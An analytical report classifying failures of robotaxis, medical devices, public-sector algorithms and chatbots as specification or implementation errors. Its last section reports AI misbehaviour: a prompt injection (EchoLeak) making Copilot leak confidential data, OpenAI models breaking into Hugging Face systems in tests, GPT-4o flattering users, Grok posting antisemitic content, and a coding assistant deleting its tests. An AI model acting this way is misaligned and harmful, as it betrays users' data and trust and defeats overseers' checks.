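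Another recall concerned overconfident predictions. At speeds above 40 mph, a Zoox car could treat a vehicle creeping out of a driveway as certain to continue, and plan a path that left no time to react if that vehicle stopped. This led to a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) shows why temporary fixes are poor evidence of cause. Zoox first kept its cars off the faster routes, which alone would suggest a specification error, but within days it corrected the software and returned the cars to those routes.

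The remaining two recalls are for unnecessary hard braking, which can cause the road user behind to hit the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) mentions eight collisions that may have resulted from it, and lists inaccurate predictions, imprecise sensor readings at close range and the detection of nonexistent dangers ahead as possible reasons. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of which involved injuries, partly to the same behaviour in Zoox cars. This behaviour fails to meet the obvious requirement that a car brake hard only when necessary.

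Neither company accepted that there was a defect. Cruise had shown data to NHTSA suggesting that unexpected braking was much less common with its cars than with human drivers, and it filed the recall to close the investigation. Zoox argued that the situations were rare and the consequences minor.

### Barriers, smoke and software faults

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven, and Waymo reported nine more. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but doesn't say which. That omission matters less here than in the flood recall, because a car can sometimes drive through water but never through a closed gate. The requirement to stop is therefore plainly implied, and the cars failed to meet it whether the fault was in detection or response.

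In June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the new software as improving an existing ability to detect and respond to smoke. If the ability already existed, it was presumably a requirement, so this failure is a performance shortfall.

Eight days before Zoox filed that report, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about cars that had blocked ambulances or driven into emergency scenes. It called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term that in ISO 21448 covers both poor specifications and poor performance and so does not settle the cause. NHTSA also said that emergency scenes are not rare, so a company that leaves them out of its requirements can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

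Only two recalls clearly involve the kind of fault that the strict reading counts. During a test in October 2021, a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai car wrongly treated a tiny rounding error as a sign that the car was in the wrong place, and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) calls this a coding error, and engineers corrected the code the same evening. Arguably, a failed check also shouldn't shut down the driving system while the car is moving, but the report doesn't show what Pony.ai had required in that situation.

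The other fault was in the map used by a Waymo car that hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in May 2024. The software had given the pole a low damage score, a rating of the harm expected from hitting it, and the map had no hard road edge to keep the car away. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) unusually mentions a written specification. Part of the remedy was to add a hard edge near such poles so that the map met Waymo's specifications. If those specifications existed before the crash, the map did not meet them, and this was an implementation error in the data.

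The two tests give different results for the recall by Avride, which is still testing its cars with a human operator in each. The cars could swerve or merge into the next lane without giving way. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) explains that the remedy added constraints on sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software identified a conflict. New rules suggest a specification error. But any requirement to change lanes safely plainly implies giving way, and the cars did not do it. That makes this an implementation error under the main question, which takes precedence, though with low confidence.

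Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one followed 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone, and the next day another drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. The other recall addresses cars' failure to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Rivers describes the behaviour but not its cause, so both recalls are undetermined. The closed-lane incidents suggest that the construction-zone remedy installed in June was not enough.

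### Two collisions with pedestrians

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing.

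Uber had also designed the system to delay hard braking by one second, to avoid false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The operator was looking at a phone. The Board named that distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber made two specification errors: it did not require the car to account for pedestrians in the middle of the block, and it assumed the operator would be attentive. The car's unstable labels for the pedestrian look like a performance shortfall, so if a steady label would have been enough to save her, this is a mixed case. Either way, confidence is high that the specification was at fault. The crash is not part of the count because there was no recall.

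The count includes the Cruise collision of October 2023 in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still struck her. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her forward. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulls the car over or keeps it stationary, depending on factors such as where the impact was. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and tried to pull over.

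Cruise found that the car would have stayed still with its updated software. On that evidence, the dragging was a performance shortfall. It would be a mixed case if Cruise had never required the car to check for a person underneath before moving, but the report does not show whether such a requirement existed.

NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It had received two crash reports and had found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. According to NHTSA's summary of the investigation, Cruise said the recall concerned only what the car does after a collision. The recall report therefore does not cover whether the cars' ordinary driving around pedestrians was at fault.

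Nineteen months after the Cruise collision, the rider of an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The car began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speeds the software could lose track of a person lying next to the car. That is a performance shortfall if Zoox had required the car to keep track of people nearby. Leaving out such a requirement would count as a specification error, because any developer could already have known of the danger from the Cruise case.

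### Verdicts and totals

High confidence means that the stated cause fits only one verdict on the broad reading. Medium confidence means that the report best supports one verdict, but an unpublished requirement could change that verdict. Low confidence means that another verdict is almost as likely.

| Recall | Vehicles or units | Reason for the verdict | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
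| Pony.ai 22E-016 | 3 | Code misread a rounding error | Coding fault | High |
| Cruise 22E-072 | 80 | Wrong prediction during a left turn | Performance shortfall | Medium |
| Cruise 23E-029 | 300 | Wrong prediction for a two-section bus | Performance shortfall | High |
| Cruise 23E-086 | 950 | Collision misclassified as a side impact | Performance shortfall | Medium |
| Waymo 24E-013 | 444 | Wrong prediction for a towed pickup | Performance shortfall | Medium |
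| Waymo 24E-049 | 672 | Map lacked a required road edge | Data fault | Medium |
| Cruise 24E-067 | 1,194 | Unnecessary hard braking | Performance shortfall | High |
| Zoox 25E-019 | 258 | Unnecessary hard braking | Performance shortfall | Medium |
| Zoox 25E-029 | 270 | Overconfident prediction at a driveway | Performance shortfall | High |
| Waymo 25E-034 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates and chains | Performance shortfall | Medium |
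| Zoox 25E037 | 270 | Lost track of a person beside the car | Performance shortfall | Medium |
| Waymo 25E084 | 3,067 | Conflicting rules, triggered by new predictions | Mixed case | Medium |
| Zoox 25E090 | 332 | Several faults in perception and manoeuvres | Performance shortfall | Medium |
| Waymo 26E026 | 3,791 | Detected water but only slowed down | Specification error | Low |
| Waymo 26E035 | 3,871 | Wrong priorities, failed recognition or both | Undetermined | – |
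| Zoox 26E044 | 105 | Existing smoke detection was inadequate | Performance shortfall | Medium |
| Avride 26E059 | 223 | Cars changed lanes without giving way | Performance shortfall | Low |
| Waymo 26E086, closed lanes (Rivers) | 4,488 | Mechanism unknown | Undetermined | – |
| Waymo, police hand signals (Rivers) | 4,488 | Mechanism unknown | Undetermined | – |

For 2022 to 2025, this table covers the same four companies that NHTSA names in its chart of automated driving system recalls. The table includes Avride because some of the Cruise and Zoox collisions also happened with a safety driver on board.

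| Verdict | Broad reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| Implementation error | 14 (74%) | 2 (11%) |
| Performance shortfall | Included above | 12 (63%) |
| Mixed case | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| Undetermined | 3 (16%) | 3 (16%) |

Specification errors therefore account for 1 of the 19 recalls, or 1 of 16 without the undetermined ones. The share would be zero if Waymo had required its cars to stop for floodwater. It would be 8 in 19, or 42 percent, if the undetermined, school-bus, left-turn, towed-pickup and Avride recalls were all specification errors.

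The verdicts on performance shortfalls also depend on counting every wrong prediction as a violation of the requirement "predict other road users correctly". A company may have accepted a certain rate of mistakes, as with the cancer model that is allowed to miss one diagnosis in ten. One bad left turn in 123,560 could be well within such a limit, and would then count as a specification error under the coding rule. If all 12 performance shortfalls were within such limits, the specification share would be at least 13 in 19. None of the reports mentions a permitted rate, but Cruise's and Zoox's arguments with NHTSA suggest that they judge their cars by how often things go wrong.

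The 14 implementation errors account for 74 percent of the recalls but only 24 percent of the recalled vehicles (6,313 of 26,018, counting a car once for each recall). The five largest recalls are all Waymo's, from December 2025 onwards, and none is clearly an implementation error. This is partly because Waymo's fleet has grown and the company tends to leave the cause blank. Rules for unusual situations, such as floods and road closures, may also cause more of the problems once cars handle ordinary traffic well, but five recalls from one company are too few to tell.

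Recall reports probably understate specification errors. A company describes what the car did wrong and what it changed, but has little reason to disclose requirements it left out. In the Uber case, the public learned only from an outside investigation that the design had not accounted for people crossing in the middle of the block.

Some specification errors may never lead to a recall, because the company sees nothing wrong with a feature it built on purpose. Tesla deliberately built the rolling stops mentioned earlier into its driver-assistance software, though it did recall about 54,000 cars in February 2022 to switch them off. The count excludes this recall because a human driver remains responsible for those cars, but its cause can be classified as a specification error with high confidence.

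## What do the records on medical and public-sector algorithms show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives nearly every medical device recall an official cause code, whereas robotaxi companies often leave the cause blank. But the code it gives most often to AI devices, "software design", covers both wrong requirements and faulty code, which makes specification errors hard to count from recall records. Audits, lawsuits and official inquiries provide better evidence. Of six well-known cases from those records, four were probably specification errors. The six are famous because they went badly wrong, so they are not a fair sample of medical and public-sector algorithms.

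### How the FDA assigns a cause

openFDA's *Device Recall Overview* defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to violate the law. A company that recalls a device to reduce a risk to health must send the agency a written report. The public entry for each recall gives the manufacturer's reason, usually in a sentence or two, and an "FDA Determined Cause" from a standard list.

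Despite that name, the analysis of the cause comes mainly from the manufacturer's own quality system, and the FDA checks whether the reasoning makes sense (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). The agency can also change the recorded cause at any time until it closes the recall.

Chen and colleagues counted the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. All the devices had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for a product that resembles one already on sale. The last column below shows the result of applying the coding rule.

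| FDA cause | Recalls | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | Could be either |
| Under investigation by firm | 37 | Undetermined |
| Process design or process control | 22 | Mostly implementation |
| Device design | 13 | Could be either |
| Software design change or change control | 7 | Could be either |
| Faulty or mixed-up materials | 4 | Implementation |
| Use error | 2 | Specification, if foreseeable |
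| Seven other causes | 9 | Various |

None of the FDA's codes refers to requirements. The "software design" code could cover both a programmer's mistake of setting up one timer for a whole ward and a manufacturer's choice of the wrong alarm threshold. Software design and device design together account for 81 recalls, exactly half. (One of the paper's tables gives 91, but the individual codes add up to 81.) Specification errors could therefore account for anywhere from almost none to about 50 percent of the recalls based on those two codes alone, or up to 73 percent if all 37 unfinished investigations also found specification errors.

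Chen and colleagues say that many of these recalls result from implicit assumptions in an algorithm's design, such as those behind a dose calculation or a diagnostic threshold. Such assumptions would be specification errors. However, they don't count these cases, and they leave a recall-by-recall study of the manufacturers' reasons for future work.

### Three recall notices

The manufacturer's reason for a recall is sometimes more informative than the cause code. Caption AI is software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps with each beat, from ultrasound video. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021), one version included unintended video frames, which could make the estimate wrong. The cause code is "software design". If nobody intended the software to use those frames, this was an implementation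 error. But we can't tell from the notice whether a learned model picked the wrong frames or ordinary code passed them along, so on the strict reading the case could be either a performance shortfall or a coding fault.

The number of affected units can help with that problem. DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps doctors assess skin lesions for cancer. Its maker recalled it in October 2025 because it might "not meet specifications" and so give incorrect results, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0583-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of the FDA entry. That wording describes an implementation error. The entry lists 343 devices but only nine affected units. A flaw in the learned model would presumably affect every device with the same software version, so a hardware or manufacturing fault seems more likely. The Caption AI recall, by contrast, covered every copy of the faulty version.

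Other recalls involve no failure. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022) concerns retinal image analysis software whose newer AI features may have lacked approval. The company told its one affected customer to stop using the version with those features. The cause code is "No Marketing Application", and the notice mentions no wrong result.

### Recalls and the learned component

Two larger studies looked at which AI devices companies recall and how soon. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Of these recalls, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.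 The FDA had not yet closed 108 of the 182 recalls, so more than half of the official causes could still change.

Lee and colleagues sorted the recalls into 109 diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 delays or losses of function, 14 physical hazards and 13 biochemical hazards. The remaining two presumably belong to their last category, changes after a device reached the market. These categories, which they call causes, describe what the device did wrong. A diagnostic error could come from a badly chosen threshold, a weak model or a broken sensor, so the study can't be used to separate specification failures from implementation failures.

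They also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This is consistent with either kind of error, because a clinical trial can reveal that a requirement doesn't fit patients' needs or that a device fails to meet a good requirement.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The recalls covered 14 of the 664 standalone software products (2 percent) and 29 of the 239 products that combined software with a physical device (12 percent).

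Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone in the United States or 18 European countries had ever reported a given type of problem with a device, and 12 of the 43 recalled devices had a report about usage. They conclude that "use-related deviations" most often triggered recalls, but they did not establish that the usage problems led to the recalls. If some did, those cases could well be specification errors, since designers can often foresee how people will misuse a device.

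Many recalls of AI devices have little to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, but its examples include slow hardware start-up and scans that the software lost or sent to more than one patient, which sound like faults in ordinary code. Other recalls in the study involved low battery life and a broken tilt mechanism.

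Adverse event reports, which hospitals and manufacturers send to the FDA whether or not a recall follows, show the same pattern. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 such reports about machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16 percent described actual harm. A single mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, and many described mechanical problems, such as a scanner arm that moved on its own. Wrong results from an algorithm were the main problem in only 25 reports, or 9 percent.

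Five of the 266 reports involved people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. At least one of them delayed getting help. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and is labeled accordingly. The manufacturer blamed user error. Under the coding rule, these are specification errors because the word "normal" predictably reassures someone with chest pain.

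Failures of the learned component may simply be harder to notice. A doctor can see that a scan is missing, but probably won't notice that a model overlooks slightly more tumours than it should. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* says it is unclear how well the FDA's reporting system works for AI-specific problems. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and a company could replace a weak model through such an update.

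### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complex health needs, and many use commercial prediction software to choose those patients. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this type assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on unusually detailed data about one widely used product.

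The product gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much their health care would cost. It predicted cost well, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Because of unequal access to care, less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the product ranked them as lower risk.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, and it does not measure the effect of changing the algorithm's target.

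Obermeyer and colleagues measured that effect separately by training new models on the same data. Switching the target from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions raised the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health. Among patients with equal scores, this cut the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84 percent.

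This is a specification error, with high confidence. The manufacturer intended the product to predict cost, and it did. The false domain assumption was that cost closely tracks need, which is a typical danger of proxy targets. The repair also supports this classification, since the new models differed mainly in what they were trained to predict.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal, so hospitals want to detect it early. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that predicts sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

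The Michigan team measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

The model also raised alerts for nearly a fifth of patients, but only 12 percent of those patients developed sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model was therefore right to raise an alert in about 2 percent of stays. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent, so the model missed roughly two-thirds of cases.

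Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh says Epic trained the model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, because the two sides disagree about the definition. If so, the failure came from Epic's requirements rather than its implementation.

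One could reasonably call it a performance shortfall instead. Epic sold the product as a way to predict sepsis, and a general requirement like that takes precedence over the labels. One could argue that predicting sepsis plainly implies warning the doctor before they have noticed it. Epic's figures and Michigan's come from different patients, which may also explain some of the gap. Scoring the same patients under both definitions would show how much of the gap comes from the target.

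Epic's remedy is also ambiguous. STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2022 that Epic was changing its definition of sepsis onset, which suggests a specification error. It also reported that Epic was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients, which suggests a performance shortfall. A specification error seems more likely, because Epic had quantified the model's performance only against its own definition. Confidence is medium, since an internal document requiring early warnings would reverse this verdict.

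### Four public systems

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. Its builders wrote rules that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. According to claimants' allegations, as recounted by a federal appeals court in 2019, the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in January and February and then lost their job, the system would count $500 for each of the quarter's 13 weeks, so a truthful claim for March would look like fraud. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as an admission.

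The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases in which MiDAS had found fraud without human involvement, and concluded that 93 percent of the findings were wrong. This was, with high confidence, a specification error, because the program followed rules that could not distinguish fraud from an ordinary discrepancy. MiDAS used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, so it does not belong in a count of machine-learning failures.

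Idaho's Medicaid programme wanted to set a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability, based on an assessment of their needs. Officials fitted a statistical formula to records of past spending and put it in a spreadsheet. Many people's budgets then fell sharply. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented some of them, says the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and that the rest still contained bad data. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitution.

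The aim of matching budgets to needs was sound, but Idaho's formula did not achieve it, so this was an implementation error in the data. Confidence is medium, because past spending can be a poor proxy for need even when the records are clean. The formula is also a borderline case of machine learning. Officials estimated it from data once, then applied it as a fixed calculation, so this report leaves it out of the machine-learning count.

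**Dutch childcare benefits.** The Dutch tax authority built a model to predict which applications for childcare benefit were most likely to contain mistakes. The model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

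This system used machine learning, and its failure can be classified with high confidence as a specification error, because the tax authority itself chose to give the model nationality as an indicator. A model that met every stated requirement could still have singled out foreigners. But the model caused only part of the scandal. Officials also made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors or missing paperwork, a rule that came from their reading of the law.

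ETS used software to catch people in Britain who sat English tests for others. The software learned from recordings and looked for the same voice on several candidates' tests. The earlier verdict on this case was "undetermined" because there was no required error rate.

Another possible error, according to the official records, is that test centres attached recordings to the wrong names. A match proves only that two recordings contain the same voice. Treating it as evidence against a particular student relies on the domain assumption that the centre labelled the recording correctly, and some centres were organising the fraud themselves. An immigration tribunal found in 2016 that the government's evidence had "multiple frailties". In 2022, the same tribunal heard fuller evidence and concluded that it was strong enough to require an answer from anyone accused. The second ruling makes a widespread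 mix-up of recordings less likely, but the error rate is still unknown, so the case remains undetermined.

### Why different records reveal different errors

A manufacturer deciding whether to recall a device mainly compares it with its own specification, so a device that meets a poor specification may have no defect to report. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's results with how ill patients were, and the Michigan researchers compared them with who had developed sepsis, so they could find a problem even when the software did what its makers had intended. Lawsuits begin with a person who has lost something, and a court can then force an agency to explain the rule behind its decision.

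| System | Source of the evidence | Machine learning? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management software | Audit | Yes | Specification error | High |
| Epic sepsis model | Audit | Yes | Specification error | Medium |
| Dutch benefits model | Official inquiry | Yes | Specification error | High |
| ETS voice recognition | Tribunals | Yes | Undetermined | – |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Lawsuits and agency review | No | Specification error | High |
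| Idaho's budget formula | Lawsuit | No | Implementation error | Medium |
| Caption AI | Device recall | Yes | Implementation error | Medium |
| DermaSensor | Device recall | Yes | Implementation error | Medium |

Three of the four machine-learning cases from audits, inquiries and tribunals were specification errors, as were neither of the two from recalls. This fits the explanation, as does the predominance of implementation errors in robotaxi recalls. But eight cases are far too few to test it properly, and two of the recall notices were chosen because their wording was unusually informative. The Idaho case is an exception because the lawsuit exposed bad data. The home heart monitor is another because reports to a device regulator revealed a harmful gap in what the product was meant to do.

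The systems also differ in how much documentation they had. A company seeking FDA clearance has to state what its device is for and how well it performs, which gives investigators a standard to judge the device against. Neither of the audited hospital products had gone through that process, and the public agencies faced no equivalent. This may explain part of the contrast between audits and recalls.

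## What do developers' postmortems of language-model failures show?

Companies rarely have to explain in public why a chatbot failed, but some publish postmortems. These are almost the only public records of language-model failures that include engineering detail. Postmortems from four companies in 2025 and 2026 cover ten failures. Under the coding rule, six were implementation errors, two were specification errors, one was a mixed case and one is undetermined. Five of the six implementation errors were faults in ordinary code or configuration, whereas most of the implementation errors behind the robotaxi recalls were performance shortfalls. That difference probably reflects which failures companies choose to explain more than how language models fail.

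### What it takes to establish a cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would need after an incident involving an agent, an AI system that can act, for example by running commands or sending emails. Activity logs show the instructions the agent received, the outside text it read, the reasoning it wrote down and what it did. System documents show how the developers trained the model and what they changed between versions. Records about tools show what the agent could do and whose passwords or keys it used.

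The coding rule needs these records, and incident databases lack them. Developers have most of them, but Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. The logs also expire. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and normally keeps none under its agreements with some business customers.

When a company publishes only an advisory, readers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from wrong requirements or faulty implementation. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak. The public advisories describe the attack, but not how Copilot's filters worked or how the model treated the hidden text, so the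 case is undetermined. If Microsoft had required Copilot to ignore instructions in incoming emails, this was an implementation error. If its engineers had assumed that emails would contain no such instructions, a false domain assumption was at least part of the cause.

### Which failures companies explain

Anthropic published a detailed account of three bugs in September 2025. The company said that it doesn't "typically share this level of technical detail" about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of the problems justified an exception (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its next major account, in April 2026, followed weeks of complaints about the coding tool Claude Code. According to Fortune (2026), some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

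Companies also decide how much to disclose about a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter users. Willison criticised the company's first explanation as "relatively thin", then praised a much fuller one published days later. The two explanations support different conclusions about whether the requirements or the implementation was at fault, as explained below.

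A postmortem's wording can matter as much as its level of detail. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, unlike a report by outside investigators. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects that this vocabulary draws attention away from decisions by designers and managers. Calling an agent "rogue" implies that it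 broke a sound rule, which suggests an implementation error before anyone has checked whether such a rule existed. This report's count excludes the break-in because the models were not deployed products.

### Bugs around the model

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's September 2025 account of three bugs that made Claude's answers worse on and off during August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and at its worst affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Another was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, which sometimes made the system miss the most probable next word.

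Anthropic's engineers fixed or worked around each bug, and the company attributed the complaints to "infrastructure bugs alone". Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and all three bugs are, with high confidence, implementation errors on both the broad and the strict reading.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a similar fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made each change. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, the engineers decided to clear the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the program keep clearing it at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

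The design was sound and the code didn't follow it, so this is another implementation error on both readings. Verification can miss such errors. This change passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Like the bug in the hospital alarm's single timer, this one appeared only under a particular condition, a long pause. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after releasing the change.

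### Settings that worked as intended

The same account covers two failures of the opposite kind. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", the setting that controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

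The software did what Anthropic wanted, so this failure is, with high confidence, a specification error. The tests had measured the loss of quality but could not show whether customers would accept it, which is a question for validation.

The other change was to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's request. The new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between actions and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic found no problem in weeks of internal testing. After the release on 16 April, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop in quality, and they withdrew the limits four days after introducing them.

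This looks like another specification error, because Anthropic attributes the damage to the instruction, not to any failure to follow it. A system prompt tells the system in plain words how to behave, and if it did not count as a requirement, almost nothing a developer writes for a chatbot would. Confidence is only medium because Anthropic had also wanted no loss of coding quality, and the word limits could be treated as a poor means to that end, like the badly chosen loss function in the cancer model.

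### The flattering ChatGPT update

The same question about rewards applies to the update OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains its chat models on good answers. The model then writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely.

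The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured this. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, completing the release on 25 April 2025. Two days later the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It has since added tests for this kind of flattery, called sycophancy, and promised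 to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

The sycophancy in GPT-4o is a performance shortfall under the coding rule, with high confidence, because the model failed to meet a requirement that OpenAI had already written down. OpenAI's longer account says that the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That suggests the company had pursued the wrong goal, which would be a specification error, but the reward signals were a means of meeting the more general requirement in the Model Spec.

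The update was an example of outer misalignment, like the coding assistant that deletes its tests. OpenAI remains unsure which changes caused the problem, writing only that each "may have played a part", but the update counts as outer misalignment whichever changes were responsible.

### Grok and the instructions nobody meant to use

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot and said the language model itself was not the cause. According to the part quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update had unexpectedly brought back instructions that the company had retired. They were live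 for 16 hours.

xAI's engineers ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. The culprits, which Willison reproduces, told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, reflecting the tone meant joining in. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

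By xAI's account, this was an implementation error, and a coding fault on the strict reading, because a mistake in the code restored instructions that the company had retired. Grok was following those instructions, which would normally make the failure a specification error, but once retired they were no longer requirements.

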